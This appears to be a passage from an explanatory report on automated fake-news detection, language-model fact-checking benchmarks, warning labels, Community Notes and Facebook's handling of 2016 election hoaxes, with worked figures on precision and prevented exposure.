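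The second task was to separate false from true among the partisan articles, counting articles that mixed the two as false. The best style classifier was 55% accurate, while calling every article true would have been 61% accurate. Its F1 was 0.46, while calling every article false would have given 0.56. Potthast and colleagues wrote in the version they published in 2018 that detecting fake news by style "does not work".

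That may be too strong for outright hoaxes, because the six partisan publishers were well-known outlets and most of their faulty articles mixed fact with falsehood. Tompkins reports that Horne and Adalı's classifier separated fake from real articles with 71% accuracy using the body text, and did better with headlines. But if a style detector does well when tested on hoax sites and the mainstream press, the results of Potthast and colleagues are a reason to suspect that it has learned to recognise partisan writing.

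Short claims are even harder to classify because they contain so little style. The statements in LIAR average 18 words, and a program has to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings. Always guessing the most common rating is right 20.8% of the time. Wang's best program using only the words reached 27.0%. Adding the speaker's name, party, job, history and other details raised this to 27.4%, or about five more statements classified correctly out of 1,283. By 2020 the best result on the words alone was 34.5%, according to *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024).

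One of the false statements in the collection is Nancy Pelosi's remark that everybody would have lower rates and better care under the new health law. Nothing in its wording distinguishes it from a true campaign promise. The only way to tell whether it is true is to look at what happened to people's insurance, which none of these programs could do.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Language models that can search the web have made the scores above history, but their own scores need just as much care.

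DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models claims that PolitiFact had checked and asked them to rate each claim on PolitiFact's six-level scale. They measured macro-F1, the average F1 score across the ratings. Without outside sources, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering scored only slightly higher. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50. Google's Gemini models did worse with search, and they hardly ever cited a page.

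The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles that seemed relevant to each claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time the nine included the article about the claim being tested, so much of the 0.90 comes from finding the right verdict and copying it. Web search gave a similar advantage, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. These results are good evidence that a model could have recognised Ending the Fed's copy of the Pope hoax, which Snopes had already debunked, but little evidence of how a model would handle a hoax that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues say they did not test breaking news.

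How often a model declines to answer also matters. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, including some that appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73% of the claims it classified, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims, so it was right on only about 42% of the full set.

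A more recent test uses claims from 2025. Community Notes is a feature on X, formerly Twitter, through which volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *CommunityFact*, turned posts and their notes into 15,992 separate claims, each true or false, and kept the newest ones for testing. Models that came out before late 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't have learned the outcome of the newest English claims in training. These are the results for 501 English claims about politics, as macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

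| Model | Answering directly | With extended reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 39.5 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 54.9 | 67.7 | 86.1 |

Search helped every model far more than reasoning did. Grok's score of 86.1 may be close to the highest this test can measure, because when the researchers judged a sample of the claims, they agreed with the labels only 90.3% of the time. The disagreements often arose because a claim depended on a contested point, such as the status of Kashmir. Stronger models have come out since, but they have little room to score higher on this test.

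In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) estimated how much a fact-checking model gains from web pages published after the claim. They worked out the publication dates of web pages in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence. A model was 84.4% accurate with all the pages and 78.2% with only those they could date to before the claim. About half of that gap came from hindsight. The rest arose because many pages had no reliable date, so the stricter test also removed evidence that a fact-checker might have had at the time.

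Lu and Setiawan also tested whether a model was relying on memorised outcomes. They gave it claims without any evidence, first as written and then with the names of people and places replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims that it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and the model now labelled nearly everything false. This is consistent with a model that had memorised how particular stories turned out. It isn't proof, because claims without names are also harder to judge, but an older model that couldn't have learned the outcomes did not show the same pattern.

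*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models by giving them evidence in stages, as it would have emerged. The more capable models identified some claims that could not yet be verified in the early stages. In the first hours of a story like the Denver Guardian's, "nobody can tell yet" may be the most accurate answer, but a platform still has to decide what to do with the story in the meantime.

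### Precision when fake news is rare

Even a detector that keeps its test score in real use can be wrong most of the times it flags something. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 political links, of which 0.7%, or 7,000, lead to sites that publish almost nothing but fabrications, as in the Twitter feeds of 2016. The detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

1. It flags 95% of the 7,000 fake links, which is 6,650.
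2. It also flags 5% of the 993,000 other links, which is 49,650.
3. Its precision is 6,650 / 56,300, or about 12%.

The detector's accuracy is 95%, yet seven out of eight flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.3% accurate.

For a precision of 90%, there can be only one wrong flag for every nine correct ones. That allows 6,650 / 9, or about 739 wrong flags among 993,000 links, a false-positive rate of 0.07%:

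| False-positive rate | Links wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,650 | 12% |
| 1% | 9,930 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 993 | 87% |
| 0.07% | 739 | 90% |

A test with a few hundred genuine articles can't establish a false-positive rate as low as 0.07%, because a detector with that rate would flag only about one in 1,300 genuine articles as fake.

Grok's score in the Community Notes test is about what a model would get if it misjudged 13% of true claims and 13% of false ones. At those rates, its precision on the million links would be under 5%. Its actual precision would be higher, because the true claims in the test concern disputed matters, while most links in a feed lead to routine news that is much easier to recognise as true. The test can't establish how much higher, because it doesn't measure the false-positive rate for routine news.

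Checking links against a list of known fake news sites avoids most false alarms, but it makes fake links rarer among those left for the classifier, which lowers its precision. If a list caught 80% of the fake links, only 1,400 would remain among more than 990,000 others, and the same classifier's precision on the remaining links would be less than 3%.

People can check the flagged links before anyone acts on them. Bozarth and Budak suggest this use for classifiers that catch most fake news but raise many false alarms. Fact-checkers around the world publish only about 110,000 checks a year, according to Saju and colleagues, so 56,300 full investigations would take all of them about six months. But reviewers would need to judge each article only once, however many people had linked to it. If each flagged article accounted for 20 links, there would be about 2,800 articles, which 35 people could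 review in a week at half an hour per article.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm 95% of the fake links they see and wrongly confirm 2% of the genuine ones. They would then confirm about 6,320 fake links and 990 genuine ones, so precision would rise from 12% to 86%, while the overall detection rate would fall from 95% to 90%. To reach 90% precision, they would have to wrongly confirm no more than about 1.4% of the genuine links they see. This is much easier than the 0.07% the detector would need on its own, because the detector has already cleared most of the genuine links. Review also takes time, and Saju and colleagues cite an estimate that false information gets 95% of its views within 24 hours.

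### Political differences in error rates

Most of the popular false stories in 2016 favoured Trump, so an accurate detector would have flagged more pro-Trump stories than pro-Clinton ones without being biased. A detector is biased if it wrongly flags genuine articles, or misses fake ones, more often for one side than the other.

The articles that Potthast and colleagues studied can illustrate the difference. Among those that made factual claims, BuzzFeed's journalists rated 225 of 501 right-wing articles false or mixed, compared with 66 of 248 left-wing ones. Two hypothetical detectors both catch 90% of the false or mixed articles on each side. The first wrongly flags 5% of accurate articles on each side, while the second flags 10% on the right and 2% on the left.

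| | Right-wing articles flagged | Left-wing articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same false-positive rate for both sides | 216 (43%) | 68 (28%) |
| Five times higher false-positive rate for the right | 230 (46%) | 63 (25%) |

The totals are similar, but only the second detector is unfair to accurate right-wing articles. The number of articles a platform has flagged therefore isn't enough to tell whether its detector is biased.

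The first detector has the same error rates for both sides, but 94% of the right-wing articles it flags are faulty, compared with 87% of the left-wing ones. A left-wing publisher could fairly complain that a flag on its side is more likely to be a mistake. When one side has a larger share of faulty articles, an imperfect detector generally can't have both the same error rates and the same precision for the two sides, so a platform has to decide which matters more.

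Bozarth and Budak found that all five classifiers wrongly flagged articles from right-leaning mainstream sites more often than articles from left-leaning ones, although for one the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The classifier with the best F1 was the most uneven, with a false-positive rate 40 percentage points higher for right-leaning sites and a rate of missed fake articles 57 points higher for left-leaning sites. The style classifier had a gap of only 10 points in false positives and none in missed fakes, and its F1 was 0.39 instead of 0.42. A builder could therefore have removed most of the unevenness by accepting a slightly lower F1.

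They give two possible explanations. The training data had few left-leaning fake news sites, so the programs may have learned to treat right-leaning content as a sign of fakery. Or some of the right-leaning outlets that the list called credible may have repeated false stories, in which case some of the flags counted as mistakes were correct. Comparing error rates by side can't settle this, because the errors are counted using the same labels. To check the labels properly, people of different politics would have to judge a random sample of articles from each side, flagged and unflagged, without seeing the publisher's name.

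Four of the five classifiers also wrongly flagged credible sites with little traffic more often than large credible ones. A detector built to catch fake sites like the Denver Guardian would have been especially likely to flag an honest small-town newspaper by mistake.

The choice of sources raises the same concern for language models that search. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models mostly cited highly rated sources whose audiences leaned left, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. These sources could still produce equally accurate verdicts on both parties' claims. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often the models call each party's true claims false and its false claims true.

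## Acting on what a detector flags

If a detector had flagged the Denver Guardian's story an hour after it appeared, nothing would have changed until Facebook acted on the flag. Facebook could have hidden the story, attached a warning or asked someone to check it. These actions differ in how much they reduce a story's reach and how much harm they do when the detector is wrong.

### What a platform can do

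A platform has six main options, and it can combine them:

| Action | How it works | Estimated effect | Cost of a wrong flag | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody on the platform can see the story | Ends all later views of that copy | A true report disappears | A private company suppresses lawful speech |
| Downranking | The story appears lower in feeds, or in fewer of them | About 80% fewer later views, by Facebook's figure | A true report loses most of its readers | Publishers may not know about it, so they can't appeal |
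| Warning label | Readers see a verdict beside the headline | About 28% less belief and 25% less sharing in experiments | Readers doubt a true report | Unlabelled false stories may seem truer |
| Prompt before sharing | The user has to confirm the share | 24% fewer shares in a test by TikTok | A few seconds' delay | Users can click past it |
| Cutting advertising income | The publisher earns nothing from visits | No good estimate | An honest publisher loses income | It won't stop people with political motives |
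| Sending it to fact-checkers | A person investigates before the platform acts | None until they finish | Wasted work | It is slow |

A platform can set a different threshold for each action it takes on a detector's output, because mistakes do more harm with some actions than with others. Suppose wrongly removing a genuine article does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fake one up. By the rule for setting thresholds, the platform should then remove an article only if the probability that it is fake is above 19/20, or 95%. If an unnecessary fact-check does a ninth as much harm as missing a fake, it should send fact-checkers every article whose probability is above 10%.

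Removal has the most obvious effect, but it is hard to study because platforms tend to do it in a crisis. Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. McCabe and colleagues found that misinformation fell, even among users who had followed those accounts, but they couldn't separate the effect of the removals from that of the attack.

Downranking works because a feed has far more items than anyone will read. The platform scores each item, largely by how likely the user is to react to it, and shows the highest-scoring items first. Lowering a flagged story's score moves it down to where few people scroll.

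The TikTok figure comes from the company's own test in 2021, which combined a prompt with a label saying the video's content was unverified, so the prompt alone may have a smaller effect. A gentler approach is to remind people about accuracy in general, which needs no detector and so can't flag the wrong story. Pennycook, Rand and other researchers sent private messages to more than 5,000 Twitter users, asking them to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. The users then shared links from somewhat more reliable news sources.

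Cutting advertising income targets the producer. In late 2016 Google permanently barred nearly 200 publishers from its advertising network for misrepresenting themselves, including by posing as news organisations. A ban like this should have worked well against Horner, who earned his money from Google's advertisements, but less well against Drobota, if his motive really was political.

### Labels, belief and sharing

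*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) tested Facebook's first warning label in an online experiment in May 2017. The 2,561 American participants saw nine headlines that looked like Facebook posts, six of them false. The false ones included the stories about the dead FBI agent and Horner's paid protester. Some people saw no labels, while others saw four of the six false headlines marked either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by Snopes and PolitiFact.

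Without a label, 29% of people thought a false headline was at least somewhat accurate. This fell to 19% with a "Disputed" label and 16% with a "Rated false" label. The labels worked about as well on headlines that suited people's politics as on those that didn't. A general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in false headlines much less, and it also reduced belief in true ones.

Neither label measurably changed how willing people said they were to share the headlines. One possible reason is that participants also had to rate each headline's accuracy, which may make people more careful about sharing, with or without a label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) raise this problem about their first experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their second, they asked only about sharing and stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture. People were willing to share 29.8% of false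 headlines when there were no labels, but 16.1% of those with the stamp.

However, the stamps also made people more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Pennycook and colleagues left a quarter of the false headlines unstamped, and people were willing to share 36.2% of these, more than when no headline had a label. Participants seem to have taken a missing stamp as a sign that someone had checked the story and found it true. In the first experiment, which used Facebook's "Disputed" wording and had 5,271 participants, people also judged unlabelled headlines to be slightly more accurate. This increase in belief was about a third as large as the drop for labelled headlines.

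Readers can reasonably treat a missing label as evidence that a headline is true. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are false, and that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and label every false one they find. Out of 100 headlines, 25 get a label. Of the 75 without one, 50 are true, so an unlabelled headline has a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. If fact-checkers examine only 5% of headlines, the chance is 51%, so the missing label is almost no evidence of truth.

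The side effect should therefore be small when readers know how little gets checked, but many don't. In the first experiment, 21.5% of the people asked thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines.

Whether labels help overall depends on how many false stories get one. In the sharing experiment, three-quarters of the false headlines had a stamp, and the overall share of false headlines that people would share fell from 29.8% to about 21%, despite the side effect. If only a fifth had been stamped and both effects had stayed the same size, that figure would have risen to about 32%. Adding "TRUE" stamps to verified headlines removed the side effect, because people could then tell that the rest were unchecked. But a platform would have to verify many ordinary news reports to do this. Clayton and colleagues found no significant side effect, though their study was too small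 to detect one of this size.

There is much firmer evidence that labels work on the stories that carry them. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. If 30% of people would have believed a headline without a label, about 22% would believe it with one. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. An earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023), reached a similar conclusion but noted that the size of the benefit depends on the label's design and the content it is attached to.

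None of these experiments measured votes, and people can change their beliefs without changing their vote. In the French experiment with a persuasion rate of 10.8%, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues also gave some voters official figures that contradicted claims by the candidate Marine Le Pen. These voters learned the correct facts but supported her just as much. Labels might work better than these corrections because they appear with the story instead of after it, but the result suggests that stopping people from seeing a story may do more.

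### Fact-checks written by language models

A language model can explain why a story is false, which a label alone doesn't do. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such explanations help. In the study, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, and some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

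The study measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. Fact-checks by people raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. For willingness to share, human fact-checks produced a gain of 9 points, and ChatGPT's produced no significant change.

ChatGPT failed to help because it judged true headlines poorly, although it correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It called only three of the true headlines true and four false, and it was unsure about the other 13. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because people took "it is possible" as mild support.

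GPT-3.5 had no web search, and the headlines were often about events its training data didn't cover. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested the same idea using GPT-5.1 with web search. In two experiments, 705 people rated how much they trusted political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them, and rated them again. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to use left-leaning sources and another to use right-leaning ones.

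Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when people used a chatbot from the other political side. The main exception was that such a chatbot raised trust less for true headlines that went against a person's politics. But people also followed the chatbot when it was wrong or inconclusive. A better model therefore does more good mainly because it is right more often, and people will still believe it when it is wrong. The experiment may also overstate the chatbot's benefit, since everyone had to ask it at least one question, which most people scrolling through a feed wouldn't do.

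Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. According to research cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), the people asking Grok leaned Republican, and its answers often reached only small audiences. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found that AI fact-checks can do more than traditional ones to discourage Republicans from sharing false claims by other Republicans.

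### What Facebook did from December 2016

Facebook announced its first measures five weeks after the election. Users could report a story as false, and Facebook would send suspicious stories to outside fact-checkers, including Snopes and PolitiFact. A story they found false got the "Disputed" flag with a link to their explanation, could appear lower in feeds, and could no longer run as an advertisement. Anyone about to share it saw a warning first. Because Facebook introduced most of the actions in the table together, it is hard to say what any one of them achieved.

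In December 2017, after about a year, Facebook replaced the flag with links to related articles, including the fact-check, beneath the story. Facebook's designers said that the flag needed verdicts from two fact-checkers, couldn't handle partly false stories, and might strengthen people's belief in the claim. The first two reasons were practical and sound, but the third is doubtful because none of the experiments above found that labels made people believe a story more. Facebook also reported that people clicked on hoaxes about as often with related articles as with the flag, but shared them less. In late 2019 it returned to an explicit label, "False information", this time covering the post itself.

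Facebook's software helped choose which stories to send to fact-checkers, and it searched for copies of those they rated false. In 2018 Facebook said that a single French fact-check, of a claim that pricking a stroke victim's finger could save their life, had let it identify more than 1,400 links on over 20 websites repeating the claim.

The best-known figure on the programme's effect comes from an email that BuzzFeed News obtained in October 2017. In it, a Facebook manager wrote that a false rating reduced a story's later views by 80%, but that the process typically took more than three days. Facebook published no data that would let outsiders check either number.

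The three-day delay matters more than the 80% reduction in views. If false information gets 95% of its views within 24 hours, as in the estimate cited by Saju and colleagues, at most 5% remain after three days. Cutting those by 80% prevents no more than 4% of the total. The benefit is larger for a hoax that keeps circulating for weeks, and larger still for later copies, which Facebook could demote as soon as its software matched them.

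The American programme ended in April 2025. Zuckerberg had announced in January that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would replace the fact-checkers with notes written by users.

### Whether engagement with fake news fell

The most direct evidence comes from the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu, who in 2019 published monthly counts of Facebook engagement and Twitter shares for 569 fake news sites from January 2015 to July 2018. Both rose until the end of 2016. Facebook engagement then fell sharply while Twitter shares kept rising, so the ratio of Facebook engagement to Twitter shares dropped by 60%.

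The comparison with Twitter rules out some explanations. If people had lost interest in political hoaxes after the election, or if many of the listed sites had shut down, shares should have fallen on both platforms. The economists also found similar trends on the two platforms for ordinary news, business and culture sites, so Facebook users hadn't stopped engaging with links of every kind. Something probably changed at Facebook that affected the listed sites in particular.

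Detection wasn't necessarily the cause. Over the same months Facebook was also restricting advertising, removing fake accounts and changing how it ranked posts. In January 2018 it began to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers, which may have hurt sites that depended on viral links more than established outlets with loyal readers. Producers may also have responded to the crackdown by putting more effort into Twitter, which would lower the ratio without reducing the total by as much. Even where detection did contribute, people made most of the verdicts.

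The list of sites is another weakness. The economists combined lists others had drawn up, mostly around the 2016 election, so they would miss a hoaxer who moved to a new web address. This would exaggerate the fall on Facebook if hoaxers changed addresses to escape its penalties.

Other measurements show different trends. The browsing records show that fewer people visited untrustworthy sites in 2020 than in 2016, and that far fewer of the visits came through Facebook. But the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, reported that Facebook engagement with outlets that regularly publish falsehoods, including large partisan ones, roughly tripled between the third quarters of 2016 and 2020. Both findings can be true if small hoax sites declined while partisan publishers grew, and Facebook aimed its measures mainly at the hoaxes.

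### Notes by users and by AI

X and Meta now rely on Community Notes. Volunteers rate one another's notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, X's algorithm splits each rating into parts:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose two equally generous raters have viewpoints of −1 (left) and +1 (right), and the overall average rating is 0.5. If the first rates a note 0 and the second rates it 1, a slant of 0.5 explains both ratings, and the note's helpfulness is 0. If both rate it 1, its slant is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. A note that appeals to only one side therefore stays hidden, however many people on that side like it.

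Community Notes seem to reduce the spread of the posts they appear on. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X, cites a study that found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. But few notes appear on posts, because a note must first be rated helpful, and only about one in ten human-written notes with enough ratings to be judged is.

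Since September 2025, X has also let language models write notes, although people still rate them. By September 2026, the daily number of notes rated helpful had risen by 86%. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. Its notes are delayed because it waits for signs that users doubt a post, and volunteers must then rate what it writes. The typical post was about three hours old when it entered the largest queue for AI writers, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest, where the demand for a note was clearest.

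Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. Raters on the left, centre and right all marked its notes helpful more often than human-written notes on the same posts. Yet only 13% of its notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human-written ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing, since the AI's notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. Raters who criticised a note were also more likely to say it wasn't needed if the AI had written it (37% against 26%), often because the model had treated a joke as a serious claim.

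Despite all this activity, most election falsehoods on X still had no note before the 2026 midterms. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that the system had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims the company examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

Community Notes coverage looks worse on Meta's platforms than on X. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) looked up posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 and found notes on 20.5% of those on X and 3.0% of those on Instagram. Meta replied that its system is young and already labels twice as many posts a day as the fact-checking programme did. The low coverage and the higher number of labels can both be true, because volunteers are correcting different posts from the ones professionals would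 choose.

In the month before the midterms, Meta published about 240 Community Notes a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. About a quarter concerned US politics, according to *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Many offered opinion or needless context instead of a correction, but some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to rate.

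Meta prefers to cite the 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes in its Community Notes program. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these totals amount to 0.036 published notes per contributor, and that neither total shows whether the notes work.

### Who should decide what is false

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* lists three main ways to correct misinformation at scale: professional fact-checking, platform enforcement, and crowdsourcing. The US government is hardly an alternative, since the First Amendment protects most false political speech.

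The argument for using professional fact-checkers is that they investigate, publish their evidence and can correct a wrong verdict. Zuckerberg argued against them in January 2025, saying they had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, people who approved of Trump did trust fact-checkers less than people who disapproved of him, by about half a point on a four-point scale.

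But distrust of fact-checkers doesn't prove they were biased. Neither does the fact that they ruled against Trump's side more often, since most of the popular hoaxes favoured him. A better argument for Zuckerberg's side is that fact-checkers also choose which claims to examine, and nobody can easily audit the claims they skip. Fact-checkers reply that they only added information and that Facebook decided what to demote.

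Platforms can act faster than anyone else, but their owners have their own interests. Mantzarlis calls the end of Meta's programme a sop to the Trump administration. On X, some of the false claims that went without notes were promoted by its owner, Elon Musk. Handing the decision to a language model doesn't avoid this problem, because someone configures the model. He et al. describe Grok, which belongs to the same company as X, as explicitly configured to give conservative answers.

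Crowds have a claim to legitimacy that the other two lack. The researcher Renée DiResta, who built her own AI note writer for the midterms, has supported Community Notes since 2022 because a correction that people from both sides accept may reach those who dismiss official ones. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) also points out that consensus has limits and that X itself runs the six AI writers that now dominate the system. Requiring agreement from both sides gives notes their legitimacy, but it also blocks them when one side firmly believes a falsehood. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis she worries that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted."

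Some of the disagreement is unavoidable. *Fact-check?* cites research in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked chatbots about, and agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. Grok agreed with them almost as often, at 57.9%. But disagreement is avoidable on questions such as whether the Pope endorsed Trump or whether the Denver Guardian was a real newspaper. A platform could reserve its harshest actions for wholly invented stories, publish the evidence each time and allow appeals. Most people could probably accept that, but it wouldn't address the slanted and half-true material that made up much of what voters saw in 2016.

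## Estimating what detection could have changed in 2016

Facebook's fact-checking programme began after the election, so it couldn't have stopped the stories that people blamed for the result. An estimate of what detection could have changed has to start with the tools Facebook already had and what it did when it knew a story was false.

### Facebook's tools before election day

In January 2015 Facebook began showing a post to fewer people if many users had reported it as false, or had shared it and later deleted it. Heavily reported posts also carried a warning. Owens and Weinsberg (2015) announced the change in *Showing Fewer Hoaxes* and said that Facebook would neither remove these stories nor judge their accuracy.

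Users' reports are weak evidence on their own. Owens and Weinsberg wrote that people reported scams and deliberately misleading news two and a half times as often as other news links. At those rates, if 1% of links are fake, only about 2.5% of reports concern a fake one. Waiting for many reports helps, but a hoax that circulates among people who want it to be true may never be reported that often. Owens and Weinsberg also found that people were twice as likely to delete a hoax after a friend pointed out that it was one. Few friends may have been willing to do that in the pro-Trump groups where Coler's team planted the Denver Guardian story.

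In August 2016 Facebook added a clickbait filter, which *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) compared to an email spam filter. A team labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait if they withheld information the reader needed or exaggerated what the article said. A program then found phrases common in those headlines and rare in others. Facebook ranked links lower in the feed if they came from a page or website that kept posting clickbait headlines, and lifted the penalty if the publisher stopped.

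Three months before the election, Facebook had a working system that classified headlines by their wording and websites by their record. Its labels marked whether a headline withheld information or misrepresented its article, regardless of whether the article was true. "Pope Francis Shocks World, Endorses Donald Trump for President" withheld nothing and accurately described an invented article. The filter probably demoted some hoax sites incidentally, because they also ran clickbait.

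Later that month Facebook automated Trending, its list of popular news topics. It dismissed the editors who wrote the list's descriptions and, according to NDTV's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, had software choose the featured article for each topic. In May, Gizmodo had published a former worker's claim that the people running the list suppressed conservative stories, which Facebook denied. Within days of the change, the list featured a false story from Ending the Fed claiming that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly backing Clinton.

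Human editors failed here too, although people often describe the episode as an algorithm replacing human judgement. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* reports that editors still screened the topics, and that Facebook said they had mistaken the Kelly story for a real one. The list later featured an article from a 9/11 hoax site. Fortune (2016) reported that the Washington Post logged the list every hour and found that it still included fake stories.

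Facebook apologised for the Kelly story on 29 August and took it off the Trending list, but did not stop people from spreading it elsewhere on the site. On 10 September a page called Conservative 101 reposted it under almost the same headline and drew 13,000 reactions, according to Poynter (2016). Finding that copy did not require a classifier, since Facebook had already admitted that the story was false.

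Days after the election, Gizmodo reported that Facebook had also planned an update to recognise hoaxes and demote or remove them. An anonymous source said that senior staff had heard it would affect right-wing sites most, and that Facebook never released it. Facebook denied building and withholding any change because of its effect on one political party. The denial leaves open whether the update existed, and Facebook didn't answer Gizmodo's direct question about it. Gizmodo couldn't establish whether the update had other faults. Slate (2016) advised scepticism because even the source couldn't say whether politics had played a part.

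There is better evidence that Facebook was reluctant to act. Nearly a dozen current and former employees told Wired, as quoted by Uproxx, that after the Trending dispute the company grew wary of anything that might look like stifling conservative news. If the update did exist, its heavier effect on right-wing sites wouldn't show that it was biased, because an accurate detector would also have flagged more right-wing sites than left-wing ones in 2016. Without the update's error rates, though, there is no way to estimate what it would have achieved.

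### The Pope story by date

The biggest hoax of the campaign is a good test of whether detection or action was missing.

| Date in 2016 | What happened | Facebook engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | WTOE 5 News, about two weeks old, publishes the story | Over 100,000 |
| 10 July | Snopes publishes its fact-check | |
| 19 July | A related site publishes the same text with Clinton in place of Trump | Over 200,000 |
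| 24 July | Snopes debunks the Clinton version | |
| Late September | Ending the Fed copies the original headline | Close to 1 million |
| 2 October | The Pope tells reporters that he never comments on election campaigns | |
| Mid-October | Another site in the WTOE network runs the story again | Little |
| Late October | FactCheck.org answers readers' questions about the story | |

BuzzFeed News's engagement figures are totals for each post, so they don't show when sharing peaked. But Ending the Fed's copy accounts for about nine-tenths of the engagement with the two main Trump versions. Most people who saw the story therefore saw it at least two months after Snopes had refuted it. Some later accounts obscure this delay. In a look back for PolitiFact, Sanders (2025) dates the original to 21 October, less than three weeks before the vote. That date may come from FactCheck.org's *Did the Pope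 Endorse Trump?*, which lists the hoax as undated and gives 21 October as the day its writers looked at it.

Software could have spotted even the first version early. WTOE 5 News belonged to a network that had been publishing hoaxes since February about celebrities moving to small towns, and Snopes staff had noticed the pattern by March. BuzzFeed News found that nearly all the sites had the same Google advertising ID in their code. A program that compared these IDs could have linked WTOE 5 News to the older hoax sites on the day it opened. By late July, the same papal statement was circulating in support of both candidates, which a simple search for repeated text would have revealed.

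In this case, Facebook had enough information to detect the false story but no rule for using a fact-checker's verdict to limit its reach in the feed. Snopes had already judged the story false, Ending the Fed's copy used the same headline, and Facebook had known since August that the site published false stories. If Facebook had matched the copy at once and cut its views by 80%, the figure it later gave for its fact-checking programme, it would have prevented roughly 70% of the exposure to the two versions, assuming that views were proportional to engagement.

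Demoting everything from Ending the Fed would have had a larger effect. Its four biggest false stories drew about a third of the engagement for all 20 stories on BuzzFeed's list, although some of them may have appeared before the Kelly mistake. One false story is a weak reason to demote a publisher, since respectable outlets also make mistakes, but a second and third would have justified it.

The Denver Guardian's hoax was the opposite case, a new claim on a new site with only days left before the election. The difference detection could have made depends largely on whether most exposure in 2016 came from stories like the Pope story or the Denver Guardian's, and that split doesn't seem to be known.

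### A formula for prevented exposure

A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

exposure prevented = share of exposure on stories caught × share still to come when flagged × cut in later views

Suppose that the stories a detector catches account for 80% of all exposure to fake news, that half of their exposure is still to come when it flags them, and that the platform then cuts views by 80%. The platform prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%, of the exposure. The first two values are assumptions, and changing the second makes an enormous difference:

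| When the platform acts | Exposure on stories caught | Still to come | Cut in views | Exposure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At publication, on copies of a refuted story | 95% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
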